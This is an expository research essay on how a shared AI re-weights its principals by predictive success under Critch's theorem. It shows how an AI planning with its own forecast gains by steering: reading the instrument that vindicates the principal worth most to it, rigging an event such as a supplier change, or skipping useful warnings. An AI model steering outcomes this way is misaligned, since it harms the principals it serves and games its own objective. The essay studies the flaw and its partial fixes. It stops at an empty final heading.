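# An AI's Own Incentive to Steer Which Principal's Beliefs Are Vindicated

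## Why would an AI give more weight to the principal whose predictions come true?

An AI system can act for several people or organisations at once, which researchers call its *principals*. A couple may share a household robot, for example, and two governments might some day run a security system together. Principals seldom want exactly the same things, so the system needs a rule for how much weight to give each one's wishes. They often disagree about facts too. Critch (2017) proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that if such principals want an arrangement that can't be made better for one of them without making it worse for another, the AI must give more weight over time to whichever principal better predicted what it observes.

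An AI also has some influence over what it observes, because it chooses its actions and often where to look. An AI that follows Critch's rule, or something close to it, may therefore be able to affect whose predictions come true, and so whose wishes it goes on to serve. *Steering* means choosing actions or observations because of whom they will prove right. Whether an AI gains anything by steering depends on details of its design.

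### Beliefs, utilities and policies

The theory describes each principal by what they believe and what they want. It represents beliefs as probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that does the laundry, and Alice thinks the chance of a dry afternoon is 80% while Bob thinks it is 50%. The theory represents wants as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob both assign 10 to washing that dries in the garden, 6 to washing that dries indoors and 0 to washing that hangs in the rain.

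*Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Putting the washing in the garden has an expected utility of 8 for Alice (80% of 10) and 5 for Bob, while putting it indoors has an expected utility of 6 for both. Although they care about exactly the same thing, Alice wants the washing outside and Bob wants it inside, only because they expect different weather.

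A *policy* is a complete rule that takes everything the AI has observed and done so far and returns its next action, or a probability for each possible action. "Check the sky at noon, and use the garden only if it is clear" is a policy. The principals choose the policy before the AI starts work, and in Critch's set-up they do not change it afterwards.

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, as judged by each principal's own beliefs and utility function at the time of choosing. If the robot cleans Alice's study on Mondays and Bob's on Tuesdays, but each would prefer the other's day, the policy isn't Pareto-optimal because swapping the days would be better for both. A Pareto-optimal policy can still be unfair. Critch points out that a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal.

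In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch gave a bargaining reason to avoid plans that could be improved for some parties at no loss to the others. Each party has an alternative to fall back on if the talks fail. A plan that misses such improvements may be needlessly worse for one party than its alternative, and that party walks away. Critch worried that countries or companies that cannot agree on a shared AI will build rival ones in a hurry.

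### When the principals agree about the facts

For principals with the same beliefs the answer has been known since Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi's theorem concerns a group whose members all maximise expected utility, and which does so itself. If the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Applied to a shared AI with two principals, this means that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of

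$$w^1U^1 + w^2U^2$$

where $U^1$ and $U^2$ are the two utility functions and $w^1$ and $w^2$ are fixed weights that add up to 1. The superscripts are labels here, not powers. A principal's *priority weight* is the share that his or her utility has in the AI's objective at a given moment, and under Harsanyi's formula it never changes.

In Critch's standard example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. It can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. A whole cake is worth 30 to the person who gets it, half a cake is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Let Alice's weight be $r$ and Bob's $1-r$. Giving Alice everything scores $30r$, giving Bob everything scores $30(1-r)$, and sharing scores 20 whatever $r$ is. So the robot shares the cake when $r$ is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives it all to whoever has more weight. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the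 cake's colour, so it makes no difference.

Harsanyi's theorem depends on shared beliefs more than its wording suggests. Critch told Filan that this assumption is in the background, as though everybody had access to the facts. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, recounts what Hylland and Zeckhauser (in 1979) and Mongin (in the 1990s) found when members of a group assign different probabilities. If the group must have one set of probabilities and one utility function, it can respect every unanimous preference only through dictatorship, in which it adopts one member's preferences and ignores the rest. Nakamura finds that the problem remains even when members' beliefs are vaguer than a single set of probabilities. Unless some probability distribution counts as most plausible for everybody, the group has to ignore someone,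 even if the members' views differ only slightly.

*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) reports that Mongin's diagnosis was "spurious unanimity": people with different beliefs and different wants can favour the same option for contradictory reasons. It is an open question whether an AI should honour such agreement. Critch's theorem treats it like any other agreement, keeping the requirement to respect unanimous preferences but dropping the requirement to use one set of beliefs for everyone.

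### Betting on the colour

Now let Alice and Bob disagree about the cake before they see it. Alice is 90% sure that it is red and gives green 10%. Bob is 90% sure that it is green. (Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, make the dispute one about the cake itself. In Critch's earlier version, and again in Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, the dispute is over the tint that the robot's sensors will register. The numbers are the same.)

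Consider the policy of giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 90% of 30 plus 10% of 0, which is 27. Bob, by his own lights, expects 27 too. Both of them prefer this to sharing, which is worth a certain 20. The same arithmetic for some other policies gives:

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Share the cake, whatever its colour | 20 | 20 |
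| Everything to Alice, whatever its colour | 30 | 0 |
| Everything to Bob, whatever its colour | 0 | 30 |
| Toss a coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
| Red to Alice, green to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Red to Bob, green to Alice | 3 | 3 |

There is only one cake, so no observer with a single view of its colour could expect the bet to yield 54 in total. The extra 14 over sharing exists because Alice and Bob each calculate the bet's value using their own probabilities. They must also disagree fairly strongly for the bet to beat sharing. The first half of the cake is worth 20 and the second half only 10, so compared with sharing, the loser gives up more than the winner gains. If Alice and Bob were each 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them and they would rather share.

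No fixed weights can produce the 27–27 policy. Suppose the robot sees the cake's colour and then maximises a weighted sum with Alice's weight fixed at $r$. If $r$ is below one third, it gives Bob the whole cake whatever the colour, and Alice gets 0. If $r$ is between one third and two thirds, it always shares the cake, and each gets 20. If $r$ is above two thirds, it always gives Alice the whole cake, and Bob gets 0.

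At the boundary $r = 1/3$, the robot is indifferent between sharing and giving Bob everything, so it could let the colour break the tie. If it shares a red cake and gives Bob a green one, Alice expects 18, and no tie-breaking rule at that weight can give her more than 20. The same holds for Bob at $r = 2/3$. A tie could produce the bet only if the robot were indifferent between giving everything to Alice and giving everything to Bob, with nothing better available. Those two options tie only at $r = 1/2$, where each scores 15 and sharing scores 20. Critch and Russell conclude from these cases that every fixed-weight robot is strictly worse than the bet for at least one of the two principals, judged by that principal's beliefs beforehand.

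### How the priority weights move

What objective does lead to the bet? Go back to the moment before the robot has seen anything, and score whole policies instead of single actions. Write $\pi$ for a policy and $V^1(\pi)$ for the utility that principal 1 expects from it, using principal 1's own beliefs, with $V^2(\pi)$ for the same thing worked out by principal 2. The *Pareto objective* is

$$w^1\,V^1(\pi) + w^2\,V^2(\pi).$$

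Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises this sum for some choice of starting weights. To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with Alice's expectation along one axis and Bob's along the other. The AI may also toss a coin at the outset to decide which policy to follow, so the points between any two policies are also available and the whole set is convex. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right-hand edge. Through any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that has the entire set on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights for which that policy maximises the sum.

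The weights in the Pareto objective are fixed. As in the cake example, though, the priority each principal gets can shift once the AI is partway through and has to pick its next action. By then, one of many possible histories has occurred. That history counts toward each principal's original expectation in proportion to the probability that principal gave it. If Alice thought it very unlikely, it mattered little to her when she agreed to the policy, so the AI can disappoint her there without lowering the objective much.

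Written out, this is the main theorem of all three papers. At step $i$ the AI chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w^1\,\mathbb{P}^1(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))\;\mathbb{E}^1(U^1\mid h_i,a)\;+\;w^2\,\mathbb{P}^2(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))\;\mathbb{E}^2(U^2\mid h_i,a).$$

- $w^1$ and $w^2$ are the starting weights on which the principals settled.
- $o_{\le i}$ stands for everything the AI has observed up to and including step $i$, and $a_{<i}$ for everything it did before that step. Together they make up the history $h_i$.
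- $\mathbb{P}^1(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))$ is the probability that principal 1's original beliefs give to those observations, given that the AI took those actions. The "do" notation treats the actions as settings that someone has dialled in. Principals get credit for predicting the world's response to the AI's behaviour and none for predicting the behaviour.
- $\mathbb{E}^1(U^1\mid h_i,a)$ is the utility that principal 1 would expect from here on, after taking account of the history, if the AI now does $a$ and keeps to its policy afterwards.

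A principal's current priority weight is their starting weight times the probability they gave to what the AI has observed. Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1 again and doesn't change the AI's choice. Critch derives the formula by treating whose outlook is correct as a hidden fact about the world, on which the AI gathers evidence.

In the cake example, if Alice and Bob each start with a weight of one half and the cake is red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 90% and Bob's by 10%. After rescaling, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, sharing it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, Alice's and Bob's numbers swap. Any starting weight for Alice between about 18% and 82% leads to the same bet.

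If the principals hold the same beliefs, both probabilities are always equal and cancel, and the formula turns back into Harsanyi's.

With more than one observation, the factors multiply. Suppose the robot notes each morning whether the bus is late, Alice thinks it is late on 60% of days and Bob on 40%, and they start with equal weight. Each late bus multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each on-time bus divides it by 1.5. After ten days with seven late buses, the ratio is about 5 to 1 and Alice has 84% of the weight. After twenty days at the same rate, she would have 96%. A principal who assigned an event zero probability loses all weight if it happens, and later correct predictions cannot restore it.

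A principal is *vindicated* when they gave the AI's actual observations a higher probability than the others did. Vindication is narrower than being right about the world, because it depends only on what the AI observes. It is also relative, so Alice can be badly wrong about the buses and still gain weight if Bob is worse.

Under this rule, the AI works harder for the goals of the principal whose predictions come true, which Desai and colleagues find a little counterintuitive. It would be unremarkable if the AI only relied more on that person's forecasts. If Bob's predictions do worse, his interests count for less, but the AI still uses his beliefs, updated on what it has seen, to work out what an action is worth to him. It does not correct those beliefs with the other principal's.

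### A running bet

Giving more weight to the principal whose predictions come true is like settling a bet. Critch and Russell imagine two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base an important decision on the answer, but if they bet $100 on it, the year matters a good deal to whoever holds the money. A shared AI is like the person holding the money, except that the stake is influence over the AI's own future decisions.

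A bet on influence appeals to both sides because each gives up control in circumstances they consider unlikely and gains it in circumstances they consider likely. In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. It makes sense for Alice to ask that the AI put her values first if they appear, and to let Bob's come first if they don't. The AI's policy is Pareto-optimal only when no bet remains that both would accept and the AI could settle, which is the point the formula describes.

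Critch told Filan that such a system settles a little bet between its principals at every time step, indefinitely, and that the priority of a principal with very inaccurate beliefs about what the system will observe would go "down and down and down". He also told Filan that he does not offer the theorem as advice on how to build anything.

### Disagreement that survives discussion

All of this assumes that the principals know they disagree and still keep their own beliefs. In the formal set-up, the policy and each party's beliefs are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Critch and Russell call the assumption about beliefs critical. If Alice learns that Bob is 90% sure the cake is green, she should consider whether he has evidence she lacks, perhaps from a visit to the bakery. If he does, she should revise her own belief,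 and they may have nothing left to bet on. The theorem applies to the disagreement that remains after each has considered the other's view and neither wants to change their own.

A theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976 seems to rule out lasting disagreement. As Lederman quotes it in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, if two people start from the same probabilities, and their present probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then their present probabilities are equal. Lederman also identifies four unstated assumptions in the proof, including that it is common knowledge between the two people that each revises beliefs by the standard rule. A lasting disagreement therefore requires either different starting points or a failure of one of these further conditions.

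Human beings seem likely to have different starting points, as Critch argued to Filan, citing differences in genes and culture. But he also doubted that people ever have full common knowledge of what they disagree about, since in his experience a longer conversation always turns up some confusion over words or some fact that one side lacked. That doubt weakens the support that cultural differences give his theorem, because the theorem requires the disagreement to be common knowledge. Critch lists as unsolved the case in which Bob has seen something that Alice has not. Alice might then want to give Bob some of her weight in exchange for the information.

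The AI also needs a way to find out what each principal believes. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published alongside the paper by Desai and colleagues, one reviewer objected that people may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another thought the rule would discourage lying, since a principal gains by supplying a model that fits reality.

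This hope can fail in the cake example. Suppose the robot relies on reported beliefs and starts with equal weights, and Alice claims to be undecided while privately remaining 90% sure the cake is red. If it is red, she has five sixths of the weight and gets the whole cake. If it is green, she has about 36%, which is just enough for the robot to share the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. By her real beliefs, she now expects 29 instead of the 27 she would expect from reporting honestly, while Bob's expectation drops from 27 to 18. The theorem still holds because it takes the true beliefs as given, but a working system would have to find them out.

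### The same arithmetic in markets

Economists knew this pattern from studying wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked whether markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs. They studied bounded economies with complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on any contingency. In these economies, a trader's long-run survival depends on beliefs and patience but not on taste for risk.

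*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) contains a worked case much like the bus example. Each period one of two states occurs, and traders with logarithmic utility and equal patience buy claims that pay out in one state or the other. After each draw, the ratio of two traders' wealth shares is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the state that occurred, which is exactly how a statistician would revise the odds between two hypotheses. Wealth in this market corresponds to priority weight in a shared AI.

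Here too, a model only needs to be less wrong than the competing one. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* simulates two people with different models of a random process. The data come from an even mixture of the two models, so neither is correct. The person whose model was closer to the mixture started with half of the goods and, after 100 periods, held 92% on average over 10,000 runs.

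In these economies, nature draws the states, and no trader's purchases change the draw. A shared AI, however, can act in ways that affect the observations used to score its principals. Its formula scores each principal $j$ on $\mathbb{P}^j(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))$, the probability $j$ assigns to the observations given the AI's own earlier actions.

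## How can the AI gain by deciding who turns out right?

Under Critch's theorem, the AI uses each principal's own beliefs to judge how good an action is for that principal. A capable AI may have better forecasts than either principal. If its own records show that the bus is late nine days out of ten, planning around Alice's 60% and Bob's 40% looks wasteful. A designer might therefore keep the rule that gives more weight to the better predictor, because the principals agreed to it, but let the AI plan with its own best forecast.

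An AI with this design can often raise its score by steering events so that the principal whose utility brings in the most points is also the one who predicted well.

### The own-forecast objective

In the *own-forecast objective*, the weights follow the principals' predictive success, but the AI plans with a different forecast, its own. Write $h$ for a complete history, meaning everything the AI does and observes from start to finish. Write $Q(h\mid\pi)$ for the probability that the AI itself gives to that history if it follows policy $\pi$. By the end of the history, principal $j$ has the updated weight

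$$\hat w^j(h)=\frac{w^j\,\mathbb{P}^j(o\mid \mathrm{do}(a))}{\sum_k w^k\,\mathbb{P}^k(o\mid \mathrm{do}(a))}.$$

This is the priority weight from Critch's formula, divided by the total. The AI then chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\sum_h Q(h\mid\pi)\,\bigl[\hat w^1(h)\,U^1(h)+\hat w^2(h)\,U^2(h)\bigr].$$

For each possible history, the AI adds up the principals' utilities, using the weights the principals would have by then. It then averages these sums using its own probabilities. The AI can raise this average by bringing about histories that the principals like better, which is what they built it to do. It can also raise the average by steering, which means bringing about histories in which whichever principal has the higher utility also has more of the weight.

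Critch's derivation shows how a designer could arrive at the own-forecast objective without noticing anything odd. In the derivation, the weights are the AI's degrees of belief about a hidden fact that settles both how the world works and whose wants are the right ones to serve. Critch calls this fact a fiction and says that many people would consider it a type error to mix what is with what ought to be. The AI in the derivation also forecasts its observations by averaging Alice's and Bob's probabilities. The own-forecast objective still treats the weights as beliefs about the hidden fact, but the AI forecasts with its own probabilities instead of the average. The AI can then be certain that an instrument will show red and learn nothing when it does, yet the weights will still shift toward Alice.

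This failure combines ideas from two literatures, neither of which describes it for principals whose weights depend on their beliefs. The first is Critch, Desai and Russell's work on shifting priorities. The second concerns a single agent that acts while still learning what it should want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) evaluates such an agent's policy using *reward functions*, which assign a number to each history, much as a utility function does. It multiplies the agent's probability for a history, the probability of each reward function given that history, and the reward, then sums over all histories. Replacing the probability of a reward function with a principal's updated weight turns this expression into the own-forecast objective.

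The running example is a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor brings 1. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother. Suppose asking her reduces the reward by 1, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because that brings 9 and asking the father brings only 1.

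### Choosing which instrument to read

The same thing can happen with Alice and Bob. The numbers in this and later examples are illustrative and come from neither literature.

Alice and Bob start with equal weights. The AI can read instrument X, instrument Y or neither. Alice thinks each instrument has a 90% chance of showing red, and Bob thinks the chance is 10%. The AI has studied the instruments and knows that X will show red and Y will show green. Afterwards it can do a job worth 10 to Alice or a job worth 1 to Bob, but it doesn't have time for both. A principal whose job it doesn't do gets 0.

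| The AI's choice | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Score if it then serves Alice | Score if it then serves Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read X (red) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Read Y (green) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Read neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The AI gets its highest score, 9, by reading X and serving Alice. But serving Alice is the better choice in every row, so she gets 10 and Bob gets 0 whatever the AI reads. Reading X adds 4 points to the AI's score without changing what Alice or Bob gets.

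Now suppose that reading X makes each principal worse off by 1, perhaps because it takes an hour that the AI would have spent on chores for both of them. Alice ends up with 9 and Bob with −1, so the AI's score is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8. The AI still reads X, because it would score only 5 without reading. Both principals are worse off than if the AI had read no instruments and served Alice, which it was going to do anyway. The same happens for any loss below 4 to each of them.

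Alice and Bob's disagreement about what the instruments will show can't justify reading X, because both can see that reading it lowers the reward by 1 and changes nothing else. Both would vote against it beforehand. The designer took the weighting rule from a theorem about Pareto-optimal policies, yet the rule produces a policy that both principals would swap for another. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

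Under other designs, the AI does not give up points to read X. An AI that has a *fixed-weight objective* and plans with a single forecast scores 5 if it leaves X alone and 4 if it reads X. The Pareto objective gives the same two scores when the AI applies it exactly.

The AI doesn't need to be certain about the instruments. If it gives red on X a probability of $q$, reading X for free scores $9q + 1(1-q)$, which is better than 5 whenever $q$ is above one half. If reading X takes 1 from each principal, the score is $8q$, and the AI still reads X if it is more than 62.5% sure of red. The AI will accept a large loss to the principals only if they disagree widely. If Alice had said 60% and Bob 40%, red on X would raise the score from 5 to 6, and the AI would accept a loss of at most 1 for each principal.

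If the AI read both instruments, red would multiply the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 9 and green would divide it by 9. The weights would be equal again and the score would return to 5. So the AI gains only if it stops after X.

### Causing the event that the principals forecast

An AI can also change what happens. Suppose Alice and Bob's firm asks each of them how likely it is to change its paper supplier by June. Alice says 80% and Bob says 20%, and neither cares whether it does. The AI handles the firm's orders, so it can make the change, prevent it, or leave the decision to a colleague who is equally likely to go either way. After June, the AI can do something worth 10 to Alice or something worth 4 to Bob.

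Suppose the AI's designers compare the two forecasts with what happened and ignore the AI's part in it. If the AI changes the supplier, Alice's weight rises to 0.8, and serving her scores 8. If the AI prevents the change, Bob's weight rises to 0.8. Serving Bob then scores 3.2 and serving Alice scores 2, so the AI serves Bob. Leaving the matter to the colleague scores 5.6, the average of 8 and 3.2. The AI therefore changes the supplier.

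Steering now affects the principals as well as the score. Bob has lost the even chance of the AI's help that he would have had if the AI had not interfered with the orders. Alice has won the bet because the AI rigged the result.

The "do" in Critch's $\mathbb{P}^j(o\mid \mathrm{do}(a))$ guards against this by giving nobody credit for predicting the AI's own actions. Once Bob and Alice hear that the AI will order from a new supplier, both will put the probability of a change of supplier close to 100%, so neither gains weight relative to the other. Changing the supplier then scores only 5, less than leaving the decision to the colleague.

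The safeguard works only where the principals agree about what the AI's actions will do. Suppose they disagree about whether a new supplier would deliver on time if the AI ordered from it. Alice says 80%, Bob says 20%, and the AI knows that the supplier is reliable. Ordering from it would vindicate Alice, even though the formula takes the AI's action into account. The AI scores 8 if it places the order and 5 if it stays with the old supplier, which would give no evidence about who is right. It would place the order even if the new supplier's paper were worse for both of them, by up to 3 each. The same problem arises with the two instruments, because Alice and Bob disagree about what the AI will see if it looks.

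The safeguard also needs a lot of information, because it uses each principal's probabilities for every series of observations under every series of actions. If the AI takes ten actions and has two options each time, there are 1,024 series of actions to ask about. Critch suggests that a machine should probably learn the principals' beliefs rather than have people spell them out. But the ordinary forecasts it might learn from, such as "80% by June", mostly leave out what the AI might do.

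### What makes a principal cheap to satisfy

In all these examples, the AI steers toward Alice because serving her is worth 10. Armstrong and colleagues similarly describe agents that push their learning toward whichever reward function is easier to maximise. In their example, it seems clear enough that banking is the easier career. But when the numbers are two people's utilities, it is much less clear what it means for one person to be easier to satisfy than the other.

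Many different utility functions represent the same preferences, including preferences between gambles. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by 3, or adding 100 to each, changes none of her choices. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit similarly changes the size of a degree and the location of zero. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that her choice matters twice as much to her as his does to him.

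Suppose we add 100 to Alice's utility in the example with the two instruments, so that she gets 110 if the AI serves her and 100 if it doesn't. Reading X now scores 0.9 × 110 = 99 and reading neither scores 0.5 × 110 = 55, so the gain from reading X rises from 4 to 44. Alice's preferences are the same, and the AI can do no more for her than before, but it would now give up as many as 44 points of each principal's utility to prove her right.

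If we add the 100 to Bob's utility instead, the AI vindicates Bob but then serves Alice. It reads Y because that scores 91, while reading neither scores 55 and reading X scores 19. Nine tenths of the weight is then on Bob, but he gets his 100 points whether or not the AI does anything for him, and serving Alice scores 91 against 90.9 for serving Bob.

A short formula covers these cases. Suppose the AI will bring about the same outcome $s$ whatever it reads. Moving an amount of weight $\Delta$ from Bob to Alice then changes its score by

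$$\Delta\,\bigl[U^{\text{Alice}}(s)-U^{\text{Bob}}(s)\bigr].$$

With the original numbers, reading X moves 0.4 of the weight and the bracket is 10 − 0, so the gain is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Adding 100 to Alice's numbers raises the gain to 0.4 × 110 = 44. If we instead subtract 10 from her original numbers, so that she gets 0 when the AI serves her and −10 when it doesn't, the bracket and the gain are both zero. So a principal can be "cheap to satisfy" in this sense just because their numbers are high, even if the AI can do nothing for them.

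A fixed-weight objective doesn't have this problem. If Alice's weight is always one half, adding 100 to her utility adds 50 to the score of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. The constant matters once the AI can change the weight that multiplies it.

The choice of units also causes trouble. With fixed weights, a designer can express Bob's utility in units a twentieth of the size, so that his job is worth 20 instead of 1, and cut his weight relative to Alice's from 1:1 to 1:20 without changing the AI's behavior. Under the own-forecast objective, the same change leaves the AI serving the same person after each reading but gives it less reason to steer. Alice now starts with 95% of the weight, and red on X can only raise that to 99.4%, so the gain from reading X falls from 4 to 0.42. If reading X harms each principal as much as before, which is a loss of 1 for Alice and 20 in Bob's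 new units, reading it scores 8.84 and leaving it alone scores 9.52. Rescaling Bob's utility is therefore enough to stop the AI from taking a reading that harms both principals.

This gives the principals a new reason to misreport what they want. Critch already lists the worry that people will exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them. Exaggeration works on any weighted sum, but a designer could look for unusually large differences between someone's best and worst outcomes. With the own-forecast objective, Bob can gain even if he reports all the differences honestly. Suppose getting his job done is worth 2 to him. If he reports 2 for having it done and 0 for not, the AI reads X and serves Alice. If he adds 100 to both and reports 102 and 100, the AI reads Y and serves Bob, because serving Bob scores 91.8 and serving Alice scores 91.

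### Putting the utilities on a common scale

The obvious response is to settle on a scale before the AI starts work, perhaps by asking people for ratings. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which concerns AI systems that change what their users want, acknowledges in its appendix that some of its verdicts depend on the reward values in its examples. It defends those values as ones people would plausibly give if asked to rate each possible change. Ratings give the numbers a basis, but if Alice calls an ordinary day 8 out of 10 and Bob calls it 5, the AI still has a reason to prefer that Alice be right, even though the difference may only reflect how each of them uses the scale.

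The simplest formal method, *range normalisation*, sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. In the example with free instruments, serving either principal is now worth 1 to that principal. Reading X scores 0.9 because the AI then serves Alice, reading Y scores 0.9 because it then serves Bob, and reading neither scores 0.5. This is an improvement because the AI no longer has a favourite, but it still gains by steering. Its score is highest when either principal has nearly all the weight and the AI serves that one.

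The AI will still do harm for this gain. Suppose reading an instrument makes each principal worse off by 0.2 on the normalised scale. A principal's best outcome, valued at 1, is that the AI reads nothing and serves them. Their worst, valued at 0, is that it reads an instrument and serves the other principal. If the AI reads nothing and serves Alice, she gets 1 and Bob gets 0.2, for a score of 0.6. If it reads X and serves Alice, she gets 0.8 and Bob gets 0, for a score of 0.72. The AI therefore reads X, which leaves both worse off if it would otherwise have broken the tie between them in Alice's favour.

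Range normalisation also has a weakness unrelated to steering. It depends only on the extremes, so it favours people who divide the world into good and bad with little in between. The paper on normalisation methods illustrates this with someone who is 99% sure of a version of utilitarianism and 1% sure of a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. Under range normalisation, a single lie under the second theory counts as being as bad as the ten billion lives of agony under the first. The 1% is therefore enough to rule out lying to a murderer at the door to save one's family.

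The paper argues for *variance normalisation*, which rescales each set of utilities so that they all have the same variance, a measure of how far the numbers typically lie from their average. It argues that this comes closer to giving each theory, or each person, an equal say. Moving the zero doesn't change the variance, so the method fixes only the unit. That is enough in the paper, where the weights don't depend on what the decision-maker does. A designer using the own-forecast objective also has to choose a zero, and the natural choice is to set everyone's average utility to 0.

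These choices can determine whose beliefs the AI vindicates. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and we weight them equally when normalising. Alice thinks five are good and five are bad. Bob thinks one is excellent, one is terrible and the other eight are middling, exactly halfway between those two. The AI can bring about an outcome that is good for Alice and middling for Bob, or one that is excellent for Bob and bad for Alice. The beliefs and instruments are the same as before, and the AI loses nothing by reading them.

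| The AI's choice | Range: score | Range: it serves | Variance: score | Variance: it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read X | 0.95 | Alice | 0.90 | Alice |
| Read Y | 0.90 | Bob | 1.91 | Bob |
| Read neither | 0.75 | Alice | 0.62 | Bob |

Under range normalisation, the AI reads X and vindicates Alice. Under variance normalisation, Bob's rare excellent outcome counts for 2.24 and Alice's common good ones count for 1 each, so the AI reads Y and vindicates Bob. There are respectable arguments for both methods, but neither was meant for an agent that can choose the weights, and both leave the AI with much to gain by choosing them.

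Variance normalisation has a further difficulty when the principals disagree. The designer needs probabilities to calculate a variance, and Alice and Bob will give different ones. The paper replies in a footnote that any coherent way of combining people's preferences that respects unanimous preferences requires a common set of probabilities anyway. That is a fair reply for the paper's purposes, but Critch's rule exists to avoid choosing a common set. The designer could use the AI's forecast, as long as they freeze it before the AI begins to act, because otherwise the AI's later choices could change the forecast and therefore the units.

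A common scale also doesn't make everyone's goals equally attainable. Suppose the AI can achieve Alice's best outcome but can reach only 0.3 for Bob, on a scale where his ideal is 1. Reading X for free scores 0.9 and reading Y scores 0.27, so the AI vindicates Alice, who really is easier to satisfy in this case. The designer could remove the difference by measuring each person's range only over the outcomes possible in the current decision. But the paper shows that any method that normalises afresh for each decision can lead to circular choices, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A.

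### Scale and difficulty in language-model training

Engineers who train language models on several rewards at once run into problems when the rewards differ in scale or difficulty. A common training method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. When there are several rewards, engineers usually add them up first. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward that varies most then dominates. In one simulated case, two rewards are unrelated and one varies five times as much as the other. By the paper's formula, the training signal has a correlation of 0.98 with the more variable reward and 0.20 with the other.

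Ichihara and colleagues also trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. A Llama model with three billion parameters raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it avoided difficult Japanese words by returning a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. When the researchers rescaled each reward by its own variation before adding the two together, the same model reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. They proved that with this method, multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change how training ranks the answers.

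That corrects for differences in scale, but not for differences in difficulty. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalise each reward separately. They report that if one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights the engineers chose. Even a large increase in the weight of the harder objective may not be enough. Counting the easier reward only once the harder one had passed a threshold worked better. For Alice and Bob, this would mean ignoring Alice's wishes until the AI had served Bob reasonably well, which is not what they agreed to.

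Both experiments show that the scale of the numbers, and how easily a system can raise them, can override the priorities people meant to set. They are not cases of steering, because they involve no principals with beliefs and no weights that follow anyone's predictions.

### When the weights don't add up to one

Another way to get the own-forecast objective wrong is to use the weights from Critch and Russell's theorem, which are not divided by their total. That is harmless when the AI is choosing its next action, but it matters when the AI compares policies that lead to different observations. In the Pareto objective, a principal's probability for an observation also serves as the forecast of it, so the undivided weights are correct. If the AI also multiplies by its own forecast, it counts the probability of each observation twice.

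Undivided weights penalise surprise. With the original numbers, reading X scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5, and reading nothing scores 5. The AI stops reading X, but for a bad reason. Any observation that the principals did not fully expect shrinks their weights, and the score shrinks with them. Suppose a third instrument is about to show blue, to which Alice and Bob each gave a 2% chance. The blue reading would warn the AI of a fault, and fixing the fault is worth 5 to each of them. With weights that add up to 1, reading the instrument and then serving Alice scores 10, so the AI reads it. With undivided weights, the same policy scores 0.2, so the AI doesn't read the instrument and misses the warning.

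Even this depends on where we set zero on the utility scale. If we subtract 20 from everyone's utility, all the scores become negative, and shrinking the weights raises a negative score. Reading nothing now scores −15, while reading a useless instrument whose result both principals thought 2% likely scores −0.3, so the AI looks for results that neither principal expected.

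## Does an exactly built version have the same incentive?

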